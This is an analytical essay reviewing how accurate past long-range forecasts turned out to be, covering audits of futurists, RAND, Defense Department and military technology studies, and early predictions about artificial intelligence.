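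Karnofsky also sees a recurring pattern in which people get 40 to 50 per cent of their interesting predictions right but state them with far too much confidence. Albright's score for Kahn and Wiener fits this pattern, but Mullins's score of about one in six for the RAND survey does not, and neither does Rantanen's count of about 20 successes on Kahn and Wiener's list. Forecasters therefore do not consistently get about half their predictions right, though Karnofsky is right that overconfidence and inaccuracy are separate faults.

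Karnofsky thinks that forecasts of transformative AI (AI that would profoundly change the world) are better founded than these writers' predictions. He believes the three mostly guessed, giving little reasoning and no probabilities. AI forecasters could draw on surveys of hundreds of researchers and on reports that took thousands of hours, and many had practised calibration. He argues that people should take AI forecasts seriously even if they are only as good as Asimov's. Stating probabilities is an improvement, but the older record gives only limited support for the idea that more effort brings more accuracy. RAND polled specialists over four rounds, and energy modellers spent years on forecasts that a simpler method could match.

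### Luu's wider and harsher audit

Later in 2022 Luu, a software engineer who had worked at Google, published a much less favourable assessment of futurists. Luu had written nearly all of it before reading other people's evaluations, and replied to Karnofsky in an appendix. To avoid choosing people for their accuracy, Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and assessed eight of them. All eight did badly, so Luu added some forecasters remembered for doing well.

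| Forecaster | What Luu used | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil, inventor | 59 predictions from a Wikipedia list | 7% |
| Michio Kaku, physicist | Part of a 1997 book | 3% |
| Patrick Dixon, business writer | A 1998 book | 10% |
| Steve Yegge, programmer | Nine predictions from 2004 | 50% |
| Bryan Caplan, economist | 23 bets, by Caplan's own count | 100% |

The other five futurists made too few checkable predictions, or wrote too vaguely, for a meaningful percentage. Luu's figure for Kurzweil is striking because an admirer had credited him with 86 per cent in an article that cited the same Wikipedia list.

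Luu accused Karnofsky of rounding up near misses, which Luu argued should count as failures. Arb's middle group contains both near misses and ambiguous cases. Luu would leave out the ambiguous ones, so by this rule each writer's score would lie between the two percentages in the first table. Luu also objected to many of the predictions Arb had marked right. One was mostly a series of questions about whether computers would spoil professional sport. Another was that something "may well" happen, which no outcome could refute.

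These objections lower the three writers' scores, but Luu accepted that they would still score well above the professional futurists if near misses were counted as failures. Nobody has scored both groups by the same rule, so it is unclear how much of the remaining gap comes from better foresight and how much from Arb's leniency with vague statements.

Luu and Karnofsky did disagree about one shared set of data. In 2020 Stuart Armstrong published volunteers' ratings of 105 predictions that Kurzweil had made in 1999 about 2019, on a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false). About 12 per cent of the ratings were "true" and 52 per cent were "false". Luu considered these totals meaningless because volunteers had chosen which predictions to skip, so he averaged the ratings for each prediction instead. Only three of the 105 averages rounded to "true". But averaging is also biased, because any disagreement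 between volunteers pulls a prediction towards the middle of the scale. It also reduced the share of "false" verdicts, to 32 of the 105, or 30 per cent. Kurzweil did badly by either method, and Karnofsky's description of the record as between "mediocre" and "fine" is generous.

### Deep knowledge and big ideas

Luu concluded that poor forecasters apply one or two favourite ideas to subjects they understand only superficially, while accurate ones know their subject deeply and learn from their mistakes. The case against relying on favourite ideas is strong. Kurzweil's favourite idea was that progress accelerates. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would be rising by more than a year every year within a decade. Luu found that the actual rate was about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States, with no sign of acceleration. Alvin Toffler,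 who wrote *Future Shock* in 1970, also believed in exponential growth and, by Luu's account, tended to choose trends that were about to stop, such as the rising speed of travel.

A forecaster can also go wrong by overcorrecting for other people's errors. The physicist Gerard O'Neill noticed that earlier writers had underestimated spaceflight, so in 1981 he predicted that there would be many space colonies by about 2010. Dixon correctly foresaw that telephone lines would become cheaper, but wrongly concluded that homes would have many of them by 2005.

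The evidence that deep knowledge leads to success is much weaker. Luu admits choosing the successful forecasters from memory, which risks selecting people who were lucky. They also had easier tasks. Yegge was writing about his own industry, mostly five to ten years ahead. Luu also praised the internal memos that Bill Gates and other Microsoft executives wrote in the 1990s, but these had no dated predictions, so Luu judged their general vision instead. Caplan won without relying on expertise, mainly by betting against other people's extreme claims. Luu notes that this method will never predict a big change until it is already very likely.

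Some well-informed people in Luu's own account were badly wrong. Steve Ballmer, also of Microsoft, had information as good as Gates's had been a decade earlier, but said that the iPhone had no chance of gaining significant market share. RAND's space specialists were right about the Moon landing but wrong about nearly everything after it. Deep knowledge may therefore help mainly over short periods, when insiders can already see the important developments.

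### Scoring by language model

Arb's audit was slow and expensive, so Jonny Spicer of the forecasting organisation Sage tested whether a language model could do some of the work. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer gave OpenAI's o1 model a single newspaper article by Asimov. Arb had found 14 predictions in the article and the model found 15, though its count varied from 12 to 17 between runs. Spicer matched ten of the model's predictions to Arb's, and seven of those ten had the same score. The model was generally harsher than Arb, and Spicer had adjusted its instructions to bring the scores closer, which probably explains some of the agreement. The test measured only whether the model agreed with Arb, so it could not show whether Arb had been too lenient.

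*Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far* (2025), also by Spicer, applied Arb's scale to a 2021 scenario about AI. Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, scored the predictions for 2022 and 2023, with 0 for wrong, 1 for ambiguous and 2 for right. Its scores differed from Spicer's by 0.75 points on average. Spicer had marked 12 of the 19 predictions right, five ambiguous and two wrong. Marking all 19 ambiguous would have produced about the same error, and marking them all right would have produced a smaller one. But o3-mini could not search the web, and language models have improved greatly since.

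## Audits that pooled forecasts from many sources

Most of the audits so far judged a single survey or the work of a few people, so a low score might only mean that those particular forecasters were bad at forecasting. Other researchers have pooled forecasts from many sources, which should better show how well forecasters do in general. Their results differ widely, with a success rate for forecasts more than ten years ahead of 14 per cent in one audit and 76 per cent in another.

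### Schnaars and the business press

Steven Schnaars, who taught marketing at Baruch College, studied the forecasts that companies use to decide which products to develop. In 1986 he and Conrad Berenson published a review of forecasts from the previous twenty years, fewer than one in four of which had come true, according to Influencer Relations' *No Alternative To Megamistakes?*. His book *Megamistakes* (1989) drew on dozens of studies and articles, including *The Year 2000* and forecasts in Newsweek, Business Week and the Wall Street Journal. About 20 per cent of the forecasts had proved accurate. Most of the others "fail big", Schnaars wrote, as quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Flawed Forecasts*.

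Many of these forecasts were about markets, so a product that worked could still count as a failure. AT&T launched its Picturephone, a telephone with a camera and screen, in 1964. Five years later, a study for the company forecast that Americans would be using three million of them by 1985. People enjoyed the demonstrations, but few would pay much more to see the person they were talking to.

Schnaars and Berenson thought that forecasters were too fond of the technology and too easily swayed by the mood of the time. The forecasters concentrated on what engineers could build and neglected questions such as who the customers were and whether the new product was worth its price. In 1968, for instance, several large companies were entering the market for fax machines, and one executive expected sales to reach 500,000 within a few years. But the machines were slow and expensive, and sales were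 still below 300,000 in 1987. Even successes such as microwave ovens and video recorders, which both went on sale soon after the Second World War, needed more than twenty years to find a mass market.

Some of the forecasts that the book counts as failures look better today. Video calls, telephones that are also computers, and information services on a home screen are now ordinary, though Schnaars could reasonably treat them as flops in 1989. They mostly arrived as functions of general-purpose computers and smartphones rather than as separate machines. A forecast that is thirty years early doesn't help a company decide what to build, but it may still be a good guide to what people will eventually want.

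Schnaars advised companies to assume that the future would resemble the present. A company that followed this advice would have avoided most of the false alarms in the book but would also have been unprepared for any discontinuity. Schnaars recognised one large exception in computing, where even boastful predictions had generally come true, at least until a slowdown in the mid-1980s. In 1962 the computer pioneer John Mauchly predicted that businessmen of the 1980s would carry personal computers in their pockets, which was close to the truth once portable computers appeared.

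Schnaars attributed the exception more to the steady direction of change in computing than to its speed. Costs fell and performance rose year after year, so each advance enlarged the market, whereas changes in other industries pushed companies in one direction and then another. He also observed that the same optimism would have produced huge errors in almost any other industry. This supports the suspicion that Kahn and Wiener did well on computers because they were optimistic about everything and computing happened to advance as fast as they expected.

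### A study for the Defense Department

In 2011 the Tauri Group, a consultancy, analysed 300 technology forecasts for the US Defense Department. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) reported the results. The researchers recorded nine attributes of each forecast and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. Mullins, one of Fye's three co-authors, also extended the work in a separate 2012 report.

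Longer-range forecasts did much worse, even though the study's 30 per cent window allowed them a larger error. According to Kott and Perconti, 38 to 39 per cent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14 per cent of longer ones. They add that the study removed forecasts for more than twenty years ahead as outliers, so the 14 per cent figure covers roughly the second decade.

Quantitative forecasts were more accurate than qualitative ones, but expert opinion produced the most forecasts that eventually came true, whether early or late. Fye concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and that quantitative methods are best at predicting when. This seems plausible, since an engineer may know that a problem is solvable without knowing how long the solution will take. If this held over long periods, an organisation worried about discontinuities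 could ask experts which ones to expect and use quantitative methods to estimate their dates.

Mullins's later audit contradicts the earlier finding about experts. Only 36 per cent of its expert forecasts had come true at any time, against 68 per cent of those from quantitative trend analysis. Nearly all of the expert forecasts came from the RAND survey of 1964, so they don't show how accurate experts are in general, but they do show that experts can be wrong about whether something will happen as well as when.

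Fye also found that forecasts about computers and about autonomous or robotic technologies were more accurate than the rest, but the data do not show why.

### Mullins's sixteen documents

Open Philanthropy commissioned a new audit from Mullins to find out whether these findings would hold for longer horizons and for subjects other than technology. The foundation chose 17 documents for their rigour and their relevance to its work. Mullins dropped one, the 1987 report of the Brundtland Commission on the environment, because it cited other people's forecasts instead of making its own. The remaining 16 included the RAND survey, *The Year 2000*, two NASA studies, the Club of Rome's *The Limits to Growth* and several United Nations projections.

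The researchers extracted 769 forecasts and discarded eight as impossible to assess. They checked 435 of the others before running out of time or evidence, so more than 40 per cent of the forecasts have no verdict, and nobody knows whether those were more or less accurate. Only 128 of the 435 were about technology, and most of the rest concerned population and the economy.

To keep the verdicts consistent, the researchers used a dictionary that defined vague terms. "Several" meant four to ten, for example, and "substantial" growth meant more than 30 per cent. They read "will", "should" and "likely" as predictions that the event would occur, and excluded forecasts that said only that it "may" or "could" happen. They tried to find at least two independent sources for each outcome, but accepted a single source for about 15 per cent of the forecasts. Even with these rules, 41 per cent of the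 verdicts needed at least a moderate amount of interpretation.

Of the 435 forecasts, 152 (35 per cent) were right. Forecasts about population (41 per cent), natural resources (40) and technology (37) did best. Those about energy and the environment were right around 30 per cent of the time, and those about the economy 18 per cent. The table below shows the results for the main methods. Its last column ignores dates and combines the audit's main figures with the twelve extreme cases that it listed separately.

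| Method | Source documents | Forecasts checked | Right | Came true at any time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 3 | 80 | 48% | 68% |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 1 | 37 | 41% | 70% |
| Models | 5 | 109 | 38% | 59% |
| Scenarios | 5 | 133 | 30% | 52% |
| Expert opinion | 2 | 61 | 16% | 36% |

(The audit's summary by method counts only four documents for scenarios and one for expert opinion, but its list of documents shows one more for each. Two further methods had eight forecasts or fewer. A short study of farming by the Battelle Memorial Institute, which combined several methods, got all seven of its checked forecasts right.)

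Mullins concluded that trend analysis is more accurate than expert opinion. The difference is large, but it is based on few documents, as the second column shows. The "expert opinion" category consists of the RAND survey and one forecast from a 2000 report by the US National Intelligence Council, and "qualitative trend analysis" consists of one NASA study of space technology. The comparison between methods is therefore largely a comparison between a few teams working on different questions.

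Quantitative trend analysis had the highest success rate of any method, 48 per cent, because of another NASA document, *Outlook for Space*, which got 19 of 28 forecasts right. Without that document, the rate would fall to about 37 per cent, slightly below the rate for models. The verdicts on its forecasts were also some of the least clear-cut, since the researchers needed a moderate amount of interpretation to judge 79 per cent of them, the highest share for any document.

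The significance tests also exaggerate the certainty because they treat each forecast as an independent trial. Forty of the quantitative forecasts came from one United Nations study of urban and rural population, so a wrong assumption about the birth rate or how fast people would move to cities would make many of them fail together.

### Did every method beat guessing?

Mullins also reported that every method was more accurate than an uninformed guess, but the test does not establish this.

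The audit calculated the success rate of a guess by assuming that each event was equally likely to happen in any of 59 years. This is the sum of the longest forecast in the sample, 36 years, and the largest error after extreme cases were removed, 23 years. For a forecast *t* years ahead, the 30 per cent window covers 1 + 0.6*t* years, so a guess has a (1 + 0.6*t*)/59 chance of success. For a ten-year forecast, this is 7/59, or 12 per cent. The average over all lengths from 1 to 36 years is about 21 per cent.

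The test's starting assumption was that a method was at least as good as guessing, to be rejected only if the method did so badly that bad luck was an unlikely explanation. Expert opinion had 10 successes in 58 forecasts, or 17 per cent, after Mullins removed three extreme failures. A set of 58 guesses, each with a 21 per cent chance of success, would do that badly or worse about 30 per cent of the time. The test therefore failed to show that the experts were worse than guessing, and Mullins took this to mean that they were better.

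By the same reasoning, a method that got five forecasts out of five wrong would also be better than guessing, because five guesses in a row fail 31 per cent of the time. Failing to show that a method is worse than guessing does not show that it is better. A test of whether it is better has to assume that it is not, and then measure how often guesses would do as well as the method did. Quantitative trends, qualitative trends, models and scenarios would all pass this test against the 21 per cent rate, but expert opinion would not.

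An appendix to the audit repeats the test with slightly different counts and gives a much worse result for the experts. It lists 9 successes in 61 forecasts and a probability of 0.04, which by the usual 5 per cent threshold would mean the experts did significantly worse than guessing. This result is also unreliable, because 9 successes in 61 against a guessing rate of 21 per cent should give a probability of about 0.15. The printed value fits a guessing rate of about 25 per cent, which the formula gives if the average covers only forecasts of 10 to 36 years.

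The higher rate makes more sense, since the audit contained no forecasts for less than ten years ahead. For the longest forecasts, even 25 per cent is too low. The RAND forecasts were mostly for 1984 or 2000, 20 or 36 years ahead, and by the formula guesses would be right 22 per cent of the time for 1984 and 38 per cent for 2000. For forecasts 33 years ahead, like those in *The Year 2000*, the formula gives 35 per cent, and the forecasts from that book were right 37.5 per cent of the time. By this measure, Kahn and Wiener did barely better than guessing, and the RAND experts did clearly worse than guessing.

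All of these comparisons still favor guessing, because they assume that every event happens within 59 years. According to a note in Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, Muehlhauser did not find the guessing models in this audit or in Fye's study convincing. The safest conclusion is that the audit provides no evidence that expert opinion beat guessing, and that its evidence for the other methods depends heavily on the guessing model.

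### Distance and the direction of errors

The success rate in Mullins hardly changed with the time horizon. It was 34 per cent for ten-year forecasts, 33 per cent for those 11 to 20 years ahead and 36 per cent for longer ones. This seems to contradict the sharp fall that Fye found, and might suggest that the distant future is no harder to forecast than the next decade.

The widening window explains much of this. A ten-year forecast had to fall within a seven-year window, and a thirty-year forecast within a nineteen-year one. By the audit's formula, guesses would be right 12 per cent of the time at ten years and 32 per cent at thirty. The ten-year forecasts therefore did almost three times as well as guesses, while the most distant ones did little better than guesses. Accuracy did fall with distance, but the scoring rule became more lenient at about the same rate.

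Mullins also found, as Fye had, that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too early as too late. But, as with the RAND forecasts, this comparison leaves out events that have not happened, so it does not disprove the common belief that forecasters exaggerate the pace of change. In the 2018 audit, 187 of the 435 forecasts had no date of occurrence, mostly because the event had not taken place when the researchers checked. Most of the target years had passed long before, so these are mainly cases in which forecasters expected too much or too soon. Some of the 187 predicted that an existing situation would continue, and the researchers did not look for a date for those. Even so, if the missing events are counted as late, forecasters must have expected events too early far more often than too late.

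Before calculating the errors, Mullins removed the twelve forecasts that had missed by more than 23 years. Nine of the predicted events had come early and three late. Five of the nine early events had happened before the forecast was made. For example, the researchers matched a 1975 robotics forecast for 1995 to an event in 1961. These five cases are more likely to be misreadings, or projections of quantities that had already passed the predicted level, than sudden advances that forecasters underestimated.

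Mullins tried to predict a forecast's error from its attributes and found no combination of them that worked. But Mullins accepted only a formula that explained about 80 per cent of the variation, which is a very high standard, so weaker relationships could easily exist.

### Military forecasts for 2020

Pooled audits can also give a much more favourable result. Kott and Perconti, both at the US Army Research Laboratory, searched for works from the 1990s that described the warfare of 2020, and chose five: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon, the findings of an Army study group, and a novel by Ralph Peters, an Army intelligence officer. They took 81 statements about ground-warfare technology from these works, including a prediction that swarms of armed drones would be able to destroy large numbers of targets.

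Ten senior Army scientists and engineers judged the statements independently, each keeping to subjects they knew. At least four assessed each statement. When the assessors disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view, giving extra weight to published evidence and to the assessors they considered most knowledgeable. The average score was 0.76 on a scale from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true).

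Statements about information technologies averaged 0.87, while those about physical technologies, such as guns, armour and vehicles, averaged 0.65. The difference is statistically significant and resembles the one Albright found between computing and other fields. Statements about sensors did best, at 0.95, and those about weapons for shooting at visible targets did worst, at 0.50.

Those weapons scored low partly because the sources disagreed. One forecast was that lasers on aircraft would be able to shoot down other aircraft, and another was that neither aircraft nor ground vehicles would have laser weapons. Two forecasts about electromagnetic guns, which fire projectiles without an explosive charge, conflicted in a similar way, so one forecast in each pair had to be largely wrong. These were among the most radical weapons on the list, so an army planner consulting the sources in the 1990s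 would have found conflicting advice about some of the most important possible discontinuities.

Other statements required little foresight. One predicted that armies would use drones as scouts, which American forces had already done in the Gulf War of 1991. Another predicted a stealthy cruise missile, and the US Air Force had one by the early 1990s. Five of the statements, all from O'Hanlon, said that something would not change or would not arrive, for example that tanks would be no lighter. Such forecasts are legitimate and can be valuable, but an average that includes them does not measure how well people anticipate new technology. Kott and Perconti used no baseline, such as a simple projection from the 1990s, to separate the difficult forecasts from the easy ones.

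They also used a more generous measure, by which 72 of the 81 statements, or 89 per cent, described areas where researchers had made significant progress and were still actively working. This is a weak test, because a line of research can remain promising for decades without producing anything usable. Kott (2019), for example, writes in *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past* that the Army's Future Combat System programme failed because it was far ahead of its time, and that planners in the 1990s should have predicted that the necessary technology was decades away.

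In the same article, Kott argues that disruptive inventions do not make the future unpredictable. Each technology improves quickly for a while and then levels off, and a new one takes over. Overall progress can look smooth because these disruptions keep occurring. As evidence, Kott plotted the performance of weapons from the longbow to the tank over seven centuries. Performance, roughly the energy a weapon could direct at a target per unit of time and weight, doubled about every 60 years until the 1830s and about every 15 years after that.

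The curve shows that a new kind of weapon need not produce a jump in a broad measure of performance. But the curve also contains a major discontinuity. Someone extrapolating in 1830 from the previous five centuries would have expected performance to double by 1890, whereas at the new rate it grew sixteenfold. Kott attributes the break to the Industrial Revolution and other upheavals of the period, which were not visible in the earlier curve. Kott also derived the measure from weapons that already existed, so the curve's smoothness does not mean that earlier forecasters would have known what to plot.

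Kott and Perconti (2025), in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, published by the NATO Defense College, repeated that accuracy was 76 per cent or better, depending on how accuracy is defined. They concluded that long-range forecasts can help NATO decide which research to fund. This conclusion is reasonable for sensors and communications, where the forecasts did best, but riskier for physical weapons. The audit also doesn't cover weapons that the forecasters failed to imagine, as Kott and Perconti had acknowledged in 2018.

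### Why success rates run from 14 to 76 per cent

| Audit | Forecasts | Years ahead | What counted as right | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schnaars | Products and markets, mainly 1960s and 1970s | Varied | The market developed as forecast | About 20% |
| Fye | Technology | 11 to 20 | Happened within the 30 per cent window | 14% |
| Mullins | Technology, population, economy and other subjects | 10 to 36 | Usually, happened within the 30 per cent window | 35% |
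| Kott and Perconti | Technology for ground warfare | 20 to 30 | Ready by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |

Whether a forecast about the Picturephone counts as correct can depend on the definition of success. Schnaars counted the product as one of the great failures because hardly anyone bought it. A forecast that AT&T would develop a picture telephone would be entirely true under Kott and Perconti's rule, because the company had offered one for sale. The 1969 forecast of three million users by 1985 would be wrong under the 30 per cent window, because AT&T had far fewer users than that in the 1980s.

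Date windows, unlike deadlines, also count a forecast as wrong if the event happens early, but this cannot explain the whole gap. In Mullins's audit, 57 per cent of the forecasts came true at some time, so ignoring dates completely would raise the success rate only from 35 to 57 per cent. Using deadlines would raise it less, because many of those events came after the predicted year.

Kott and Perconti's final scores gave partial credit to only 10 of the 81 statements; the other 71 scored either 0 or 1. Their counts imply that at least 56 statements, or 69 per cent, were entirely true, so counting only those would still give a much higher figure than in the other audits. The assessors were also sometimes strict. Most of them gave only half credit to the forecast of a combat aircraft with tilting rotors, although the US Marines had been flying the V-22 Osprey, a tilt-rotor transport, since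 2007.

The audits also treated vague or cautious forecasts differently. Kott and Perconti excluded statements that were too vague to assess, while Mullins kept many imprecise ones by assigning them a fixed meaning. Excluding vague statements probably raised Kott and Perconti's score if those statements would otherwise have received partial marks or none. Their treatment of caveats probably lowered it, because they turned statements that a technology might be available if research went well into plain predictions that it would be available. Mullins excluded forecasts that used words like "may", so forecasters in that audit did not lose marks for events they had only called possible.

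The choice of sources probably accounts for much of the remaining difference. Fye and Mullins used the same 30 per cent window, and Mullins worked on both studies, yet forecasts for 11 to 20 years ahead succeeded 14 per cent of the time in the first and 33 per cent in the second. The second study also covered population and the economy, but these subjects did not raise its success rate, since its technology forecasts did slightly better than its average. Using different documents was apparently enough to more than double the success rate. Kott and Perconti's sources had further advantages. Several of the forecasters worked closely with the armed forces, whose research programmes helped determine which weapons would exist by 2020, and nearly half of the statements concerned information technologies, which were advancing rapidly at the time.

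Accuracy can vary widely between areas of technology even when one person judges all the forecasts. In 1976 George Wise sorted a large number of past forecasts into 18 areas. According to O'Reilly's *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments*, the share of correct forecasts ranged from 18 per cent for housing to 78 per cent for new materials, with a median of 45 per cent. That range is about as wide as the gap between Fye's results and Kott and Perconti's. Both extremes come from small groups, 22 forecasts for housing and 18 for materials, so luck may have played a part. Still, an auditor who had collected only forecasts about materials would have judged technology far more predictable than one who had collected only forecasts about housing.

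## Forecasts of artificial intelligence from 1957 to 1973

Forecasts of computing did better in the audits than those of most fields, but several of the best-known computer scientists were badly wrong about artificial intelligence. They expected machines to match human intelligence within a few decades at most. That did not happen, even though computers became faster and cheaper at an extraordinary rate.

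### The famous predictions

On 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon told a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh that there were already machines "that think, that learn, and that create". He had prepared the speech with the computer scientist Allen Newell, and they published it in 1958 as *Heuristic Problem Solving*. They predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion (unless the rules barred it), "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem", and write music that critics considered beautiful. They also predicted that by then most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about programs.

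Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes Simon and Newell's evidence for these predictions. They admitted that successful programs were "still very few". One had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, another played a fair game of checkers, and their own program could find proofs in logic. A computer at the University of Illinois composed music in the style of Palestrina.

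The chess prediction came true in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. In Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon*, a chess expert recalls laughing at the prediction when Simon made it ("I knew too much about chess"). The theorem prediction was also decades late. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, but mathematicians had formulated the problem. The other two predictions are harder to score. Whether the music prediction came true, for example, depends on which critics one asks.

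Other forecasts of the period were about intelligence in general. Muehlhauser (2016) traced many of them to their original sources. The main ones came from Simon, Marvin Minsky of MIT and the British mathematician I. J. Good.

| Forecaster | Made | Forecast | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1959 | "a really useful artificial brain" | 1972 to 1989 |
| Simon | 1960 | Machines "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do" | 1980 |
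| Minsky | 1961 | "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence" | Minsky died in 2016 |
| Good | 1965 | An "ultraintelligent machine", as "more probable than not" | 2000 |
| Minsky | 1967 | "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved" | "Within a generation" |
| Minsky (disputed) | 1970 | "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" | 1973 to 1978 |

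No machine fitted any of these descriptions in time. Writers often date Simon's sentence to 1965, when it appeared in one of his books, but Muehlhauser dates it to 1960 and thinks people exaggerate its boldness. Simon added that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. But this concerns which jobs people would still have, rather than what machines could do, so his technical claim was as bold as it sounds. A country can have a comparative advantage in wheat even if its neighbour produces everything more efficiently, and people could likewise keep some jobs even if machines could do all of them.

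Minsky's supposed forecast of 1970 is much more doubtful. It comes from a Life magazine article by Brad Darrach, and Minsky vehemently denied having said it. He later claimed to have shared the view of John McCarthy, another founder of the field, that an intelligent machine would take between four and four hundred years. Muehlhauser could not find Minsky endorsing that estimate before 1981, so he may not have held that view in 1970. Darrach was certainly careless. He called Alan Turing "Ronald" and wrote that the robot Shakey could, with the right equipment, explore the Moon for months without instructions from Earth, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Darrach also reported that other researchers predicted fifteen years rather than eight, but this is no better evidence than the disputed quotation. Minsky's forecast of 1967 is safer to cite because he wrote it himself.

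### Translation, intelligence tests and robots

The 1964 RAND survey polled a panel rather than a few enthusiasts, but its AI forecasts were no more cautious. The automation panel's median date for a machine that would understand standard IQ tests and score above 150 was 1990, with quartiles of 1984 and 2000. In the previous round, the median had been 1995 and the upper quartile 2025. Between the two rounds, Gordon and Helmer had defined understanding a test as being able to answer questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. The half of the panel with later dates may have chosen earlier ones because the definition made the task look easier.

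Muehlhauser later cited the survey's phrase "high-IQ machines" as an example of a forecast too vague to judge, and asked whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count. It would count under the panel's definition, so the forecast was clearer than most in the survey. It was also wrong, because no machine could pass such a test by 2000.

Two panels expected automatic translation to arrive in the 1970s. In 1966, a committee of the National Academy of Sciences reported that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of it. The US government then cancelled its funding for the research. Mullins counted automatic translation as 25 years late. *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), a short article for RAND, lists it among the predictions that came true. Both verdicts are reasonable, because Bauman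 asked only whether the technology had arrived.

The automation panel also expected robots to be widely used as household servants, refuse collectors and sewer inspectors before 1990. Gordon and Helmer seem to have had doubts, since they mentioned household robots only in their description of 2100.

Kahn and Wiener were more careful in 1967. Their hundred "very likely" innovations included computer assistance with translation and medical diagnosis, but they listed "true" artificial intelligence among the less likely possibilities. They recognized that a computer might help with many intellectual tasks without being generally intelligent.

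### How typical was the optimism?

Muehlhauser concluded that excitement about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that some, but not all, of the earliest researchers thought human-level AI might take only a couple of decades. The evidence is limited, because only five of the 65 forecasts by individuals in one collection were made by the earliest AI scientists before 1971, and most early publications in the field do not mention when human-level AI might arrive. Researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it, so the surviving forecasts probably overstate how optimistic the field was.

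Some prominent people disagreed openly. At a panel discussion in 1961, McCarthy told John Pierce, the head of research at Bell Labs, that Pierce's picture of computing was "almost completely false" because it took no account of progress. Minsky said it was possible, though he doubted it, that an IBM 704 with more memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas. A 2015 smartphone was about 2.9 million times as fast as the 704. Pierce, who admitted he was no expert on computers, asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live that long. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, mostly sided with Pierce.

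In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider cited an Air Force study that expected machines to do little thinking of military significance on their own before 1980. Licklider suggested that once people and computers had learned to work as partners, they would do so for about 15 years, but he added that the 15 might be "10 or 500". McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 and, according to the roboticist Hans Moravec, aimed to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade. By 1972 McCarthy would no longer name a date, because he thought the field still needed fundamental discoveries.

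The best evidence of wider opinion is a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. They estimated how long it would take to build a computing system with the intelligence of an adult human. Donald Michie, who led AI research at Edinburgh, reported the poll in the *Nature* article "Machines and the Theory of Intelligence" (Michie, 1973). He wrote that there was no objective basis for forecasting the field's progress and that one could only record opinions.

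| Expected wait from 1972 | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% |
| More than 50 years | 42% |

(The shares add up to 101 per cent because of rounding.)

AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* gives the median forecast as fifty years, which is longer than in almost all later surveys. This may overstate the respondents' caution, because they seem to have had only five options, and someone who expected AI in 35 years might have chosen fifty. Still, nearly three-quarters of them expected AI to take longer than Simon had predicted in 1960, and the 42 per cent who chose more than fifty years were right by most people's standards.

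The poll doesn't show that opinion had been so divided in 1957. By 1972, researchers had seen machine translation fail, and Muehlhauser found that most of them had recognised how difficult their task was by the early to mid-1970s. Michie also explained little about the method, so it is impossible to tell how representative the sample was. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that it is unclear whether Michie ran the poll himself. The respondents also didn't say how confident they were.

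### Errors of date and errors of method

The chess prediction was mainly wrong about the date, because the basic method that programs of the period used did work once computers were fast enough. A program listed its own possible moves and the opponent's replies, as far ahead as time allowed. It scored each final position and then worked backwards, assuming that each side would choose its own best move. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking two moves ahead for each side means examining about 1.5 million sequences, and looking four moves ahead means more than two trillion. Programmers tried to save time by ignoring unpromising moves, as human players do. Deep Blue also searched selectively, but it examined around 200 million positions a second.

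Many early researchers, however, wrongly expected success at chess to reveal the principles behind all intelligence. Deep Blue could only play chess, so anyone who had forecast general intelligence from progress in chess would have been wrong, even if they had correctly predicted when a computer would become chess champion. A 1982 article in Fortune, which Muehlhauser quotes, called this kind of mistake the "first-step fallacy", the assumption that a simple success is the first step towards a practical intelligent machine.

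Simon and Newell did try to build a more general program. According to National Academies Press' *Allen Newell*, their General Problem Solver set the pattern for AI research for almost a decade. It compared the present situation with the goal and searched for steps that would reduce the difference. But such a search becomes unmanageable when there are many possible steps, a difficulty Michie called the "combinatorial explosion".

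Michie illustrated the difficulty with the puzzle of whether 31 dominoes, each covering two squares, can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two opposite corners are removed. Trying every arrangement is hopeless, at least on larger boards. But the dominoes cannot cover the board, because each one covers one white square and one black, and the missing corners are the same colour. Programmers could give a computer this piece of knowledge, but they did not know how to make it discover such shortcuts for itself.

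Supplying the knowledge by hand worked well in narrow fields. The program DENDRAL identified chemical compounds from laboratory measurements, and for certain classes of compound it outperformed chemists with doctorates. In one case, its chemical rules narrowed 11,428,365 possible structures to 22,366 using one kind of measurement, and adding a second kind left only one.

Understanding ordinary language takes far more knowledge. Michie quoted an example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, in which city councilmen refuse a group of women a permit for a demonstration. In one version the reason is that "they" feared violence, and in the other it is that "they" advocated revolution. Readers can tell who "they" are in each version because they know something about politics. Michie concluded that a program able to interpret any text would need as much knowledge as the people who write texts.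 Nobody managed to write all of this knowledge down as rules. Machine translation became good only when programs learned from enormous collections of text, using far more computing power than anyone had in 1973.

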